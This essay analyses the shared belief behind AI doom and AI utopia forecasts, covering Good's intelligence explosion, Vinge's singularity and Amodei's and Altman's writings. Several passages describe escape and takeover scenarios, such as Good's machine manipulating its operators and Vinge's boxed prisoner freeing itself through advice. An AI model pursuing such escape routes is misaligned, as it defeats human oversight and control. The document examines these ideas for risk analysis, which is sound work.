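# Belief in AI's Transformative Power as the Shared Premise of AI Doom and AI Utopia

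## What AI doom and AI utopia predict, and the belief they share

People who think about the long-run future of artificial intelligence (AI) often make one of two extreme predictions. Some expect advanced AI to kill everyone or permanently take control of the future from humans. Others expect it to cure most diseases, end poverty and make work optional. Both predictions start from the belief that AI will become overwhelmingly powerful.

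In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him explaining that in a takeover AI systems would "call the shots", and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as one person against the US military. Six weeks earlier the entrepreneur Elon Musk, sitting beside President Trump at the White House, had predicted an "age of abundance". *Elon Musk* (Hilotin, 2026) reports him saying that once there are robots and superintelligence, "everyone in the world can have better medical care than anyone here". Despite their opposite attitudes, both men expect AI to change the world far more than the smartphone did.

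### The forecasts and their vocabulary

The doom forecast is that advanced AI will probably, or may well, cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Many people who make this forecast are far from certain. Christiano puts a takeover at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible, and hopes governments will slow it and lower the odds. The forecast also doesn't require that everyone die. Christiano thinks a takeover would probably kill many people, but he counts even one that everybody survives as the end of human self-determination. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review to which more than 100 experts contributed, describes loss of control as a situation in which AI systems escape everyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". It also defines a passive version, in which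 people come to rely on AI for so many decisions that they gradually lose control without a struggle.

The abundance forecast is that advanced AI will end most disease, poverty and drudgery. Musk calls the economic part "universal high income". The phrase plays on universal basic income, a regular cash payment that keeps people above a minimum. Musk means that machines will produce enough goods and services for everyone to live well. Abundance alone would not be utopia, since a rich and healthy population could still be unfree or miserable.

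Predictions of AI doom and AI utopia both rest on the power premise, the belief that AI will become powerful enough to remake or end human civilisation. This premise concerns only what AI will be able to bring about, not whether the result will be good or bad.

Transformative AI is AI whose effect on society is comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) takes this definition from a 2016 formulation by Holden Karnofsky. Electricity changed daily life nearly everywhere, but Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone still place it below the industrial revolution, which sharply changed the long-run trend in world output. They also point out that AI could be transformative without matching all human abilities. Anyone who expects transformative AI has already accepted the "remake" half of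 the power premise, but accepting the "end" half requires believing something more.

Superintelligence, by contrast, is defined by ability. It means an AI that far surpasses the best humans at almost all intellectual work. On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an order telling US agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The order kept the existing legal definition of AI, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026), so the new term may now cover even a spam filter in federal documents. Six technology executives signed alongside Trump, but their signatures are not evidence that they expect superintelligence in the older sense, the sense that matters to the forecasts.

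Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, or what is good. These aims can conflict. A system that faithfully serves a tyrant, for example, is aligned only with its user. Bengio and colleagues define misalignment as an AI's propensity "to use its capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values ...", and note that which humans this refers to depends on the context. Their definition distinguishes what a system can do from what it tends to do. Misalignment is a nuisance in a weak system, but Christiano fears it in a very capable one.

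### What the power premise does and does not imply

Put exactly, the thesis is that each forecast needs the power premise and that neither follows from it alone.

The predictions of AI doom and AI utopia both depend on AI becoming transformative. If AI never becomes more than an excellent office assistant, it can neither overrule humanity nor abolish disease. Vaccines, economic growth and better government might still abolish disease, but the utopian forecast would be wrong because it predicts that AI will do it.

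The doom forecast depends on AI becoming powerful, provided that "powerful" covers entrenchment as well as superior strength or intelligence. The broader meaning is needed to include passive loss of control, in which people might hand their decisions to mediocre machines out of convenience, without being overpowered. For that loss to be permanent, the machines would have to run so much of society that people could no longer remove them.

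Christiano's warning combines an estimate of AI's power with a separate judgment about whether people can control it. According to the summary of a long interview in Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he gives a 1 in 3 chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. He also thinks that no single current approach to alignment has better than even odds of letting people control such a system. A listener could accept the first estimate and still be optimistic by trusting the alignment methods more than Christiano does. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reported that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made the same two points at the Toronto event, saying that superintelligence is closer than people expected and that we do not know how to keep it under control.

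The abundance forecast depends on further conditions. Hilotin lists what Musk's version assumes, including cheap and reliable humanoid robots, far more automated manufacturing, and plentiful energy and computing capacity. Even if all of these conditions are met, the owners of the machines might keep the proceeds. In July 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, made broad access an explicit condition, predicting growth and new opportunities provided that superintelligence is widely available and not controlled by a few people (Revell, 2026, *Zuckerberg predicts more jobs and entrepreneurship if superintelligence is widely distributed*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, included a similar condition, "(and good governance)", in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), an essay on the coming abundance. Such conditions date back to at least 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an ultraintelligent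 machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to control it.

A weaker version of the premise leaves the outcome just as uncertain. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) compares AI to the industrial revolution and predicts long-run growth after a turbulent start, with results that depend more on the institutions that govern AI than on what the technology can do.

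A little arithmetic shows how much weight the premise carries. If both outcomes require powerful AI, and the world can finally settle into only one of them, then a person's probabilities for the two cannot add up to more than that person's probability for the premise:

P(doom) + P(abundance) ≤ P(power)

Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%, according to a 2024 Axios column, *Behind the Curtain*. If that doesn't happen, Amodei said, "it'll go not just fine, it'll go really, really great". Taken literally, this leaves almost no room for AI to be only moderately useful. It implies that Amodei is nearly certain AI will be powerful, even though he is unsure whether it will bring doom or abundance. A sceptic who sees only a 5% chance of AI becoming that powerful can put the chance of doom at 5% at most, however little they think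 of alignment research.

### Three claims that sound like one

The remark that "both sides think AI will be enormously powerful" is easy to agree with, partly because it can slide between three different claims:

- People in both camps hold the power premise. This is a claim about people, and one checks it by reading what they write or by asking them.
- Both forecasts require the power premise. This is a claim about logic. It would be just as true if nobody had ever made either forecast.
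- The power premise is true. This is a claim about the world, and only evidence about AI and its effects can settle it.

The Axios column runs together what people believe about AI, whether they are right, and why they might want to believe it. It says that both sides see AI as "unimaginably gigantically powerful", adds "Probably true!", and then passes on a colleague's comment that the view is also "self-serving", since it puts the work of the people who hold it at the centre of the universe. None of these claims supports the next, and a belief that flatters the people who hold it can still be correct.

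Keeping the claims apart also helps readers avoid giving too much weight to the agreement between the two camps. Two witnesses who dislike each other are more convincing than two friends when they tell the same story, but only if they came to it independently. If both camps took their shared belief from the same earlier writers, or both gain from it, their agreement is much weaker evidence that the belief is true.

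### Who holds the belief

The best-known document on the question is the *Statement on AI Risk*, which the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit organisation, published on 30 May 2023, as the German broadcaster DW reported in *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). Its single 22-word sentence states that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside such dangers as pandemics and nuclear war. A longer preamble explains that people find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that the statement is meant to publicise how many experts share that concern. Hinton signed it, as did Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, and the chief executives of the leading AI companies: Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

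The sentence gives no probability or date and doesn't explain how extinction would happen. Someone could sign it while thinking that extinction had a one-in-a-hundred chance and that abundance was the likely outcome. It is therefore weak evidence that the signatories forecast doom. It is much better evidence that they take the power premise seriously, because ranking a technology with nuclear war implies thinking it could become that dangerous. Even so, signing commits them only to a view about what AI could become, whereas the premise is about what it will become.

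By 2026 the people arguing about AI had split into camps. In September the news agency AFP described them in a guide, which the South African broadcaster eNCA carried as *Doomers and boosters* (2026). Its "doomers" include Amodei, Hinton and Bengio, the physicist Max Tegmark, who organised a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for two decades that a sufficiently powerful AI would wipe out humanity. The accelerationists, led by the investors Marc Andreessen and David Sacks, want AI development to go faster, with little or no regulation. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes the chips, wants the same speed. The accelerationists call the doomers a "cult" and accuse them of fronting for companies that want regulation to crush their rivals. In between, AFP places large companies that talk about safety while they keep building AI, including Google,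 Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI.

Several people don't fit neatly into either camp. Amodei has rejected the label "doomer". AFP's guide describes Musk as an early backer of OpenAI who feared what Google might do with AI, and as a signatory of the pause letter, but two weeks after AFP published it, he was at the White House promising abundance. According to *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026), Altman predicted nanobots and a cure for the common cold in a December 2026 podcast, then said in the same podcast that governments will need to limit how much more intelligent than people AI may become, since "things that we can't understand may also be harder for us to control". The camps disagree about what to do about AI, and a person can switch camps or hold both positions without thinking AI any less powerful.

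Observers with quite different sympathies have noticed this shared belief, including journalists at Axios. Amodei, an AI insider, makes a similar point in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), writing that most people underestimate both how good and how bad AI could be. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025), which criticises both doomers and accelerationists, compares a text from Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns of extinction, with Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which concentrates on the harm AI does to marginalised people now. MIRI fears machines that improve themselves, and in the paper's reading Andreessen celebrates the same prospect. However, one manifesto per camp is a small sample, and manifestos are better evidence of how a movement presents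 itself than of what its members think.

Oldenburg and Papyshev also find that all three texts, including DAIR's, recognise AI's "transformative potential", but this stretches the phrase. DAIR treats AI neither as a threat to human survival nor as a source of growth, and insists that people can refuse to build it. It agrees with the others that AI matters, which is a much weaker claim than the power premise.

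AFP's guide sorts everyone by how fast they want to go, so it has no camp for people who reject the premise. It puts the computer scientist Yann LeCun with the accelerationists and notes that he has spent years dismissing warnings of existential danger as overblown. But a person might dismiss those warnings because they expect AI to stay weak, or because they expect it to be powerful and obedient, and only the first reason conflicts with the power premise. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University oppose the premise more clearly. They regard AI as a normal technology that will change society as electricity or the internet did, over decades and under human control. Both contributed to the *International AI Safety Report*, on which Narayanan and Hinton served as senior advisers.

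## I. J. Good's "last invention" and Vinge's singularity

The best-known argument for expecting overwhelmingly powerful AI takes up one paragraph of Irving John Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good was a statistician who had broken German codes with Alan Turing in the Second World War. His paper is largely about the brain and how engineers might imitate its networks of nerve cells. He had tried out the ideas in talks in October 1962 and January 1963, according to a note of his reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*. He found it curious that people so seldom made his main point outside science fiction.

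### The argument, step by step

Good's paragraph has five parts:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of these intellectual activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines. There would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.
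4. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make.
5. All this holds only if the machine is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The first part is a definition, so it can't be false, though it might describe something that nobody will ever build. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* makes the usual argument that somebody will build it, because no known principle rules out an AI more intelligent than any living person, and competing governments and companies have every reason to want one. The lack of a known obstacle gives this prediction some support but doesn't prove it.

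Design is intellectual work, but Good compares the machine with "any man", one person at a time, and no single person designs and makes a modern computer. That takes whole industries, with factories, laboratories and power stations. *When Machines Improve Machines* objects that the latest tools have always helped to build the next ones, and that strong versions of the argument seem to treat human software engineers as "by far the main bottleneck". If progress depends on chip factories and slow experiments, a brilliant designer will spend much of its time waiting for them. A defender of Good could fairly answer that people would run many copies of the machine and have some of them improve the factories. But factories take longer to rebuild than programs, so the explosion might be slow.

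The third step is better than it looks. Suppose the first ultraintelligent machine is the best that human designers can make. It is a better designer than they are, so it should be able to improve on their best work, which is itself. Its successor is a better designer still, and the reasoning repeats. What this leaves out is the size of each improvement. Say that the first redesign adds an amount g to the machine's ability, and that each later redesign adds r times as much as the one before. If r is less than 1, the total gain never exceeds

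g / (1 − r)

If the first redesign gains 10 points on some scale and each later one gains half as much as the one before, the total gain never exceeds 20 points. If each gain is at least as large as the last (r is 1 or more), the total has no ceiling. How fast the gains arrive depends on how long each redesign takes. Redesigns that took a year, then six months, then three months, and so on, would all fit within two years, while redesigns that each took longer than the last could spread the same gains over centuries.

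Good doesn't establish the value of r or the timing, so "unquestionably" is too strong. Yudkowsky, who takes the explosion very seriously, analyses it as "cognitive reinvestment", in which intelligence is used to produce more intelligence, and describes its economics as an open problem. Good's conclusion could still hold if r is low, because machines might already be far more capable than people by the time they stopped improving.

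In the fourth step, people no longer need to invent, but they could go on doing so for pleasure, as they still play chess against each other. The step also assumes that the machines share what they invent, which is why the proviso matters. Without it, an ultraintelligent machine might be the last human invention because nobody is left to make another. The documentary filmmaker James Barrat complains in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from his book *Our Final Invention*, that people who quote Good almost always cut the proviso. On organism.earth's quotations page, *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, the sentence stops just before it.

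Good also guessed at the cost of an ultraintelligent machine. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had said that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary intellect would be uneconomical, but thought it "fairly probable" that for double the cost it could be ultraintelligent. If so, nobody would want to stop at the human level, since twice the money would buy a machine that outclasses every scientist.

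Good gives no calculation for this guess. Twice the money might buy two machines, or one that thinks twice as fast, but it is not obvious that either would amount to a genius. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge later asked, in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), whether a dog's mind running at very high speed for a thousand years would arrive at any human insight. In Good's favour, the brains of brilliant people are much the same size as everyone else's, so the step from ordinary to brilliant may add little cost. But his definition requires a machine far beyond the most brilliant person at everything. If the cost rose by a factor of a hundred instead of two, his reply to Bowden would be weaker and the machine would arrive later, but it would not be impossible.

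### Can a docile machine teach people to control it?

The proviso looks circular. Good relies on the machine to tell people how to keep it under control, but it will do so only if it is already docile.

The argument isn't entirely circular, because a machine could be docile enough to answer one question honestly without being certain to stay docile through every later redesign. A little docility could therefore be enough to secure lasting docility. But people would first have to produce that initial docility by some other means, and Good's paragraph gives no method. The machine's answer wouldn't show whether they had succeeded, because a machine that wanted to escape could also offer instructions for controlling it, and it would by definition be cleverer than the people reading them. They would need instructions they could check for themselves, as a mathematician can check a proof without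 being able to discover it. It is unclear whether instructions for controlling a superior mind could be checked this way.

Good later described how a machine could begin to escape human control by giving advice that people accept. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early warnings, quotes a 1970 article in which Good considers the suggestion that people could simply switch off the power. Good wrote that the machine could recommend its own operators, advise paying them well, and choose older men who wouldn't worry about losing their jobs. Then it could replace them with robots. It could have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and, if necessary, imprisoned or executed. Good concluded that people must keep an eye on the "motivation" of machines, as they should with politicians.

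Yet in 1982 Good was again willing to build the ultraintelligent machine first. Philosophers had failed for 2,500 years to solve the problems that seemed to stand in the way of designing an ethical machine, and one approach he would not rule out was to let the ultraintelligent machine solve them.

People doubted that machines would stay obedient long before Good's paper. The English writer Samuel Butler predicted in 1863 that machines would one day hold "the real supremacy over the world", and urged people to destroy every one of them. Turing argued in 1951 that once machines began to think, they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should expect them to take control at some stage.

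The mathematician Norbert Wiener came closest to describing the difficulty in Good's proviso. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he compared the machine to a slave whose owner wants him to be both clever and obedient, and wrote that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". His example was a Greek philosopher who was enslaved by a less intelligent Roman and must often have ended up directing his master. The comparison assumes that a clever machine would have wishes of its own, as the philosopher did, though a machine might not.

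Wiener also worried that because machines work faster than people can follow, they may do damage before anyone understands what is happening. If the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum output, he may go bankrupt, surrounded by bottles he can't sell, before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener wrote that people had therefore better be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. This warning would hold even if nobody ever built an ultraintelligent machine, since the factory is faster than its owner without being more intelligent.

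### Survival and extinction in one author

Good's paper opens with a sentence that could come from someone campaigning for faster AI: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." But he expects the machine to benefit people only if it is docile, and he predicts that people will fear such machines, respect them and perhaps love them. Barrat thinks Good believed that only better thinking could solve problems such as the nuclear arms race. In Barrat's view, Good had also already seen machines help save his country. Barrat is guessing at Good's reasons, though Good did later connect the opening sentence with the Cold War.

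Good saw both outcomes as possible six years before the famous paper. In a 1959 report, which Muehlhauser also quotes, he wrote that once machines could design better machines, people would no longer have to work. In a single sentence, he said this explosion might result in "a Utopia" or "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled the problem. He thought the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

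Good's chapter in *The Scientist Speculates*, a 1962 book that he edited, is about problems that even helpful machines might cause. Barrat quotes him predicting overpopulation, because disease would disappear, and unemployment, because robots would be so efficient. The machines would have to offer political and economic advice to compensate for the problems they had caused. The abundance forecast includes the same end to disease and drudgery, but Good also considered what would follow from it.

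In 1998 the IEEE Computer Society gave Good its Computer Pioneer Award and asked him for a biography, which he wrote in the third person. In it he recalled the first sentence of the 1965 paper and added that he "now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction'". He wrote that we cannot prevent the machines from taking over, because of international competition, and that we are lemmings.

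Barrat found the note after Good's death in 2009, when he visited Blacksburg, Virginia, where Good had taught, to learn how Good had arrived at the idea of an intelligence explosion. Barrat had always counted Good among the optimists, so he was surprised when Leslie Pendleton, Good's former assistant and friend of thirty years, told him that Good had changed his mind. She couldn't at first remember the occasion, but on Barrat's last day in town she gave him a copy of the biography.

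The note keeps most of the 1965 argument. Good still thought that people would build ultraintelligent machines powerful enough to determine humanity's fate. He repeated his old prediction that man would probably construct "the deus ex machina in his own image", a reference to the god lowered onto the stage in ancient drama to rescue the characters. But he no longer expected people to remain in charge. His reason was rivalry between countries, which would apply even if somebody knew how to build a docile machine.

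Barrat calls this a U-turn, which seems too strong. Good had written about extermination in 1959, and in 1970 he imagined a society of machines continuing after humans had died out. If the machines were not conscious, he thought such a world would have zero value, which he considered better than the negative value of the many human societies in which most people had lived in misery. By 1998 he had come to think the bad outcome more likely, but it had been part of his argument for almost forty years.

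### What Vinge thought Good had missed

Vinge wrote his essay for a symposium that NASA sponsored in March 1993. He predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He called this event the singularity, a point beyond which "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He traced the word to the mathematician John von Neumann, who in the 1950s had spoken of technology approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Von Neumann seemed to be thinking of ordinary progress speeding up, whereas for Vinge superhuman intelligence was the essential thing. (Ray Kurzweil later gave the word a broader meaning, a period of transformation driven by exponential technology.)

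Vinge saw AI as only one of four routes to the singularity. Computer networks might also "wake up" along with their users, people might merge with their machines, or biologists might improve the human brain. Vinge thought amplifying human intelligence was probably easier than building AI, and he had hoped it would also be safer. He ended up unsure of this, because millions of years of deadly competition had shaped human nature, and a mind built from scratch might be kinder.

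Vinge quotes Good's paragraph, including the proviso, but complains that Good "captured the essence of the runaway" without following it to its worst consequences. Such a machine, Vinge argues, would be no more humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. The criticism is fair to that paragraph, where Good writes as though keeping the machine under control were a matter of asking it how, but less fair to his 1959 and 1970 passages.

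The engineer Eric Drexler had suggested that people could use superhuman machines safely by confining them or building rules into them. Vinge rejected both ideas. Against confinement, he asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house, with only limited communication with masters who think a million times more slowly. Over years, the prisoner could surely think of "helpful advice" that would happen to set the prisoner free. Ten years of the prisoner's thinking would take about five minutes of the masters' time. This prisoner differs from the masters only in speed, and Vinge expected a mind of higher quality, which he called strongly superhuman, to differ from ours far more deeply.

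The prisoner escapes by giving advice, as the machine does in Good's story about the power switch, so the argument depends on the masters acting on advice they can't properly check. If they asked only questions whose answers they could verify, the prisoner's speed would help it much less, but they would also lose much of the benefit they built the machine to provide.

Vinge objects to rules such as the laws that Isaac Asimov's fictional robots obey because he thinks any rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than its unrestricted rivals. Human competition would then favour the more dangerous models. He gives no evidence for this opinion, and it need not be true of every rule, since some restrictions make a product more reliable and buyers may prefer it for that reason. Vinge still found the idea of an obedient machine attractive. He imagined a willing slave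 a thousand times as capable as its owner, who could grant every safe wish and still have 99.9% of its time free.

Vinge also thought competition made the singularity impossible to prevent. He argued that every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so passing a law against such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He thought this would remain true even if every government in the world were terrified. Good gave much the same reason five years later. The historical record is more mixed than either man allowed. Most countries gave up biological weapons under a 1972 treaty, but the Soviet Union signed it and secretly kept a large programme. Vinge did think people could have some influence over how the singularity begins. He compared it to an avalanche, which small things can set off, but admitted that the right nudge may be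 hard to identify.

Vinge wrote that human extinction was possible if the singularity came, and that extinction might not be the most frightening outcome. Minds equivalent to ours might survive as components inside larger ones, working with a single-minded dedication that would have put a person of his time in a mental hospital. In the best outcome he could describe, humans would become their own successors, be kind to those who stayed unaltered, and live as long as the universe allowed. But a mind that never grew would come to resemble a repeating tape after a few thousand years, and one that kept growing would have less and less in common with the person it had been. Minds that could copy and merge parts of themselves might no longer be separate people.

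Vinge concluded that from one angle this vision fits "many of our happiest dreams", and from another it is a lot like his worst case. Good's 1959 sentence had offered two outcomes, depending on how the machines behaved. Vinge was considering just the favourable outcome here, and he couldn't say whether it was good. He thought the new era would be too different to fit our ideas of good and evil, which assume separate minds that stay much the same. Two people could therefore accept all his predictions and still disagree about whether to welcome the result.

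### The two deadlines

Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did. His guess about the engineering has held up much better. He expected the first such machine to use "vast artificial neural circuitry" and to do an enormous number of things in parallel, and today's leading AI systems are artificial neural networks that run on highly parallel chips.

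Vinge was more careful about dates, because a friend had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising such things for the past thirty years. He gave fixed dates so that his prediction wouldn't always be thirty years away, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He based this mainly on how steadily computer hardware was improving. At a workshop in 1992, most participants had expected machines to match the brain's raw computing power in ten to forty years, although a minority thought that the computers of the day might fall short by a factor of ten billion. If the event never came, Vinge wrote, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because people couldn't automate increasingly complex design work, and nothing would ever "wake up".

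The singularity did not come before 2005, and the computing power available for AI kept growing instead of levelling off. As of December 2026, AI systems outdo the best people at some kinds of intellectual work and carry out part of AI research themselves, though how much they speed it up is disputed. That is short of what Vinge described and far short of Good's machine, which must surpass everyone at every kind of intellectual work. Vinge's window has four years left. If the singularity does not happen by then, his hardware-based forecast will have failed, as Good's did. That would not affect Good's argument about what an ultraintelligent machine could do, which never depended on a date.

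## What it means to say that AI will be overwhelmingly powerful

Good defined his ultraintelligent machine by its ability alone, and writers about AI often slide from ability to power without noticing. In June 2025 Altman wrote that in some respects ChatGPT was "already more powerful than any human who has ever lived", as The Washington Times (2025) reported. ChatGPT could discuss more subjects than any person, with millions of people at once. But it owned nothing, commanded no troops and ran only as long as OpenAI chose to run it. In the ordinary sense of the word, a small-town mayor had more power. (Narayanan and Kapoor base an objection to the whole power premise on this gap between capability and power.)

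### Six things that "powerful" can mean

The belief that AI will be overwhelmingly powerful combines predictions about six different things:

- Level of ability is how well a system does intellectual work, compared with people.
- Generality is how many kinds of work it does well.
- Autonomy is how long it can pursue a task without a person directing it.
- Speed of improvement is how quickly each generation of systems overtakes the last. A system can think very fast without getting any better.
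- Number of copies is how many instances of the system can run at once.
- Leverage is how much the system's decisions change the physical and political world.

A system can be very powerful in one sense and much less so in another. Chess programs have outplayed the best humans for about twenty years but can do nothing else. The software that opens the gates of a dam has great leverage but almost no intelligence.

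In his 2024 essay on AI's benefits, Amodei describes in unusual detail what he means by powerful AI, which he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, mathematics and writing. It can do anything a remote worker can do with a computer, and it can spend days or weeks on a task, asking questions when it needs to, like a good employee. Its developer can run millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. It has no body, but it can control robots and laboratory equipment.

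The number of AI copies matters as much as how intelligent each one is. A million copies running at 10 to 100 times human speed could do as much thinking in a day as 10 to 100 million people. That assumes the copies can divide the work neatly, which isn't always true. For example, a million mathematicians don't prove a theorem a million times as fast as one does.

Of the six, autonomy is among the easiest to measure. Amodei's essay on AI's risks, *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), cites a finding by the evaluator METR that Claude Opus 4.5 had about a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person four hours. By November 2026, METR put the best public models at up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks. That is more than three working days, so AI has reached the lower end of Amodei's "days or weeks" on this kind of work, which is mostly software with checkable answers. Leverage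 is much harder to measure because it depends on what people let AI systems do.

### Grades of transformation

Powerful AI can also be defined by its effect on society, whatever the machines are like. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone distinguish three grades of such AI, all involving practically irreversible change, meaning change that no group has the will, knowledge and resources to undo.

- Narrowly transformative AI changes one area of life, as nuclear weapons changed war.
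- Transformative AI changes most important areas of life, as electricity did. One sign of it would be a rise in productivity across the economy.
- Radically transformative AI goes further and changes the measures of human progress and well-being as sharply as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

The names can mislead, because "transformative AI" in Karnofsky's sense corresponds to the top grade here and not to the middle one.

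Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone don't claim that AI will progress from one grade to the next. Steam power went on to help transform whole societies, but nuclear weapons did not lead directly to broader change. Radical change might also come without a milder change first as a warning. AI would not need to be one brilliant machine to reach the top grade, since many separate services could reach it if together they did most of the work people are paid for.

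The grades are a poor guide to danger. Nuclear weapons belong to the lowest grade because they transformed only one area of life, yet a large nuclear war might end civilisation. An AI that only designed pathogens would be narrow in the same way. Showing that AI will stay narrow would therefore be strong evidence against the "remake" half of the power premise, but much weaker evidence against the "end" half.

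### Power without a deadline

A person can believe that AI will become overwhelmingly powerful and still expect nothing dramatic before 2100. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) collects expert quotations that show how much beliefs about AI's power and its timing can differ. Bengio, who takes extinction seriously, gave a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 20 years for superhuman intelligence. LeCun told the World Economic Forum that progress would take "years, if not decades", but he also told *Time* that a "super-smart" system might one day help science and business. His disagreement with the doomers is therefore partly about timing.

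A prediction that powerful AI is "near" can refer to when AI becomes that capable or to when it changes the economy. Amodei thinks AI could be more capable than everyone within one or two years, but allows one to five years for it to disrupt half of entry-level office jobs. Companies need time to adopt technology that already works, so AI could be close to surpassing everyone even if daily life has barely changed.

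The claim that AI is inevitable is also separate from the claim that it will be powerful. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), the OpenAI leaders Altman, Brockman and Sutskever argued that stopping superintelligence might take "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might fail. Their reasons were its enormous benefits, its falling cost, the growing number of developers and the general direction of technology. Only the first of these depends on AI being powerful, since even a weak technology is hard to ban if it is cheap and popular.

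Amodei goes further in 2026, writing that the creation of powerful AI was "probably inevitable" once people had invented the transistor. Yet he wants democracies to deny advanced chips to autocracies for a few years and use that time to build AI more carefully. He must therefore think people can still influence when AI becomes powerful and who has it first.

Many people who want to stop AI accept the premise only conditionally. They believe AI will become overwhelmingly powerful if people keep building it. The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same conditional form. This is enough to support a warning, but a forecast of doom also requires predicting that people will keep building AI.

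### Amodei's hopeful essay and his alarming one

Amodei has written about both his hopes and his fears for AI, so his two essays are a good test of whether hope and fear rest on the same belief. Axios called the second a sequel, written to jar its readers. In it, Amodei repeats his 2024 definition of powerful AI in full. The AI he fears has the same ability, generality, autonomy and capacity to be copied as the AI he hoped for. His views on its speed of improvement and its leverage changed between the essays.

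In 2024 Amodei dwelt on five things that limit what intelligence can achieve:

1. The outside world has its own pace. Cells grow no faster because a genius is watching them.
2. Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of clever theories, and what they lack is a bigger accelerator to choose between them.
3. Some systems are so chaotic that a huge increase in computing power extends a forecast only slightly.
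4. Laws, habits and governments get in the way.
5. Nothing can break the laws of physics.

He compares intelligence to the pilots in an air force, who are little use without planes. He therefore expects AI to fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years, but is very sceptical that it could fit 100 years into one. In a footnote, he predicts that AI will probably help to build better AI, but that the same limits will make the effect smaller than people might imagine.

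By 2026 Amodei had moved self-improvement from the footnotes to the main text. Axios reported that AI was doing 90% of the programming for Anthropic's products, and Amodei thought that one generation of AI might build the next by itself within one or two years. He worried that whichever country reached this stage first could keep extending its lead. AI could improve quickly inside a data centre while cell cultures outside grew as slowly as ever, so the two essays don't flatly contradict each other. But he had come to think that self-improvement, which he once played down, could settle the balance of power between countries.

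The change in the AI's leverage is larger. In the 2024 essay, the AI has to wait for experiments to finish. In 2026, Amodei writes that the same country of geniuses would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to, and he compares a nation facing it without similar AI to mice at war with humans.

At least one of the five limits applies to medicine but largely not to conquest. Laws and consent hold back only a system that respects them, as Amodei acknowledged in 2024, and a conqueror doesn't need to run clinical trials. But drone factories still take time to build, and a rival government is probably at least as hard to predict as a cell. Amodei replies that AI could take control of existing robots and self-driving cars, or pay people to act for it. That makes a takeover conceivable, but he doesn't estimate how long it would take or what might delay it, both of which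 he considered carefully for biology.

His economic expectations also rose. In 2024 he described growth of 20% a year in developing countries as a "dream scenario" that would not happen by default. At that rate an economy doubles in less than four years. In 2026 he recalled suggesting that sustained growth of 10–20% might be possible, but did not mention developing countries. He also called much faster growth almost guaranteed.

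### Altman's warnings and promises

Altman's writings are harder to compare because he didn't use the same definition in each. In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, Altman (2015) called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He considered an engineered virus more certain to happen, but less likely to kill everybody. In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, he wrote that if the machine wiped people out, it would probably do so while pursuing some other goal rather than out of hatred, because the resources people use could help it achieve most goals.

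That story requires a machine that is very capable, acts on its own goals, and has enough leverage to take resources from people who want to keep them, but it doesn't require many copies of that machine.

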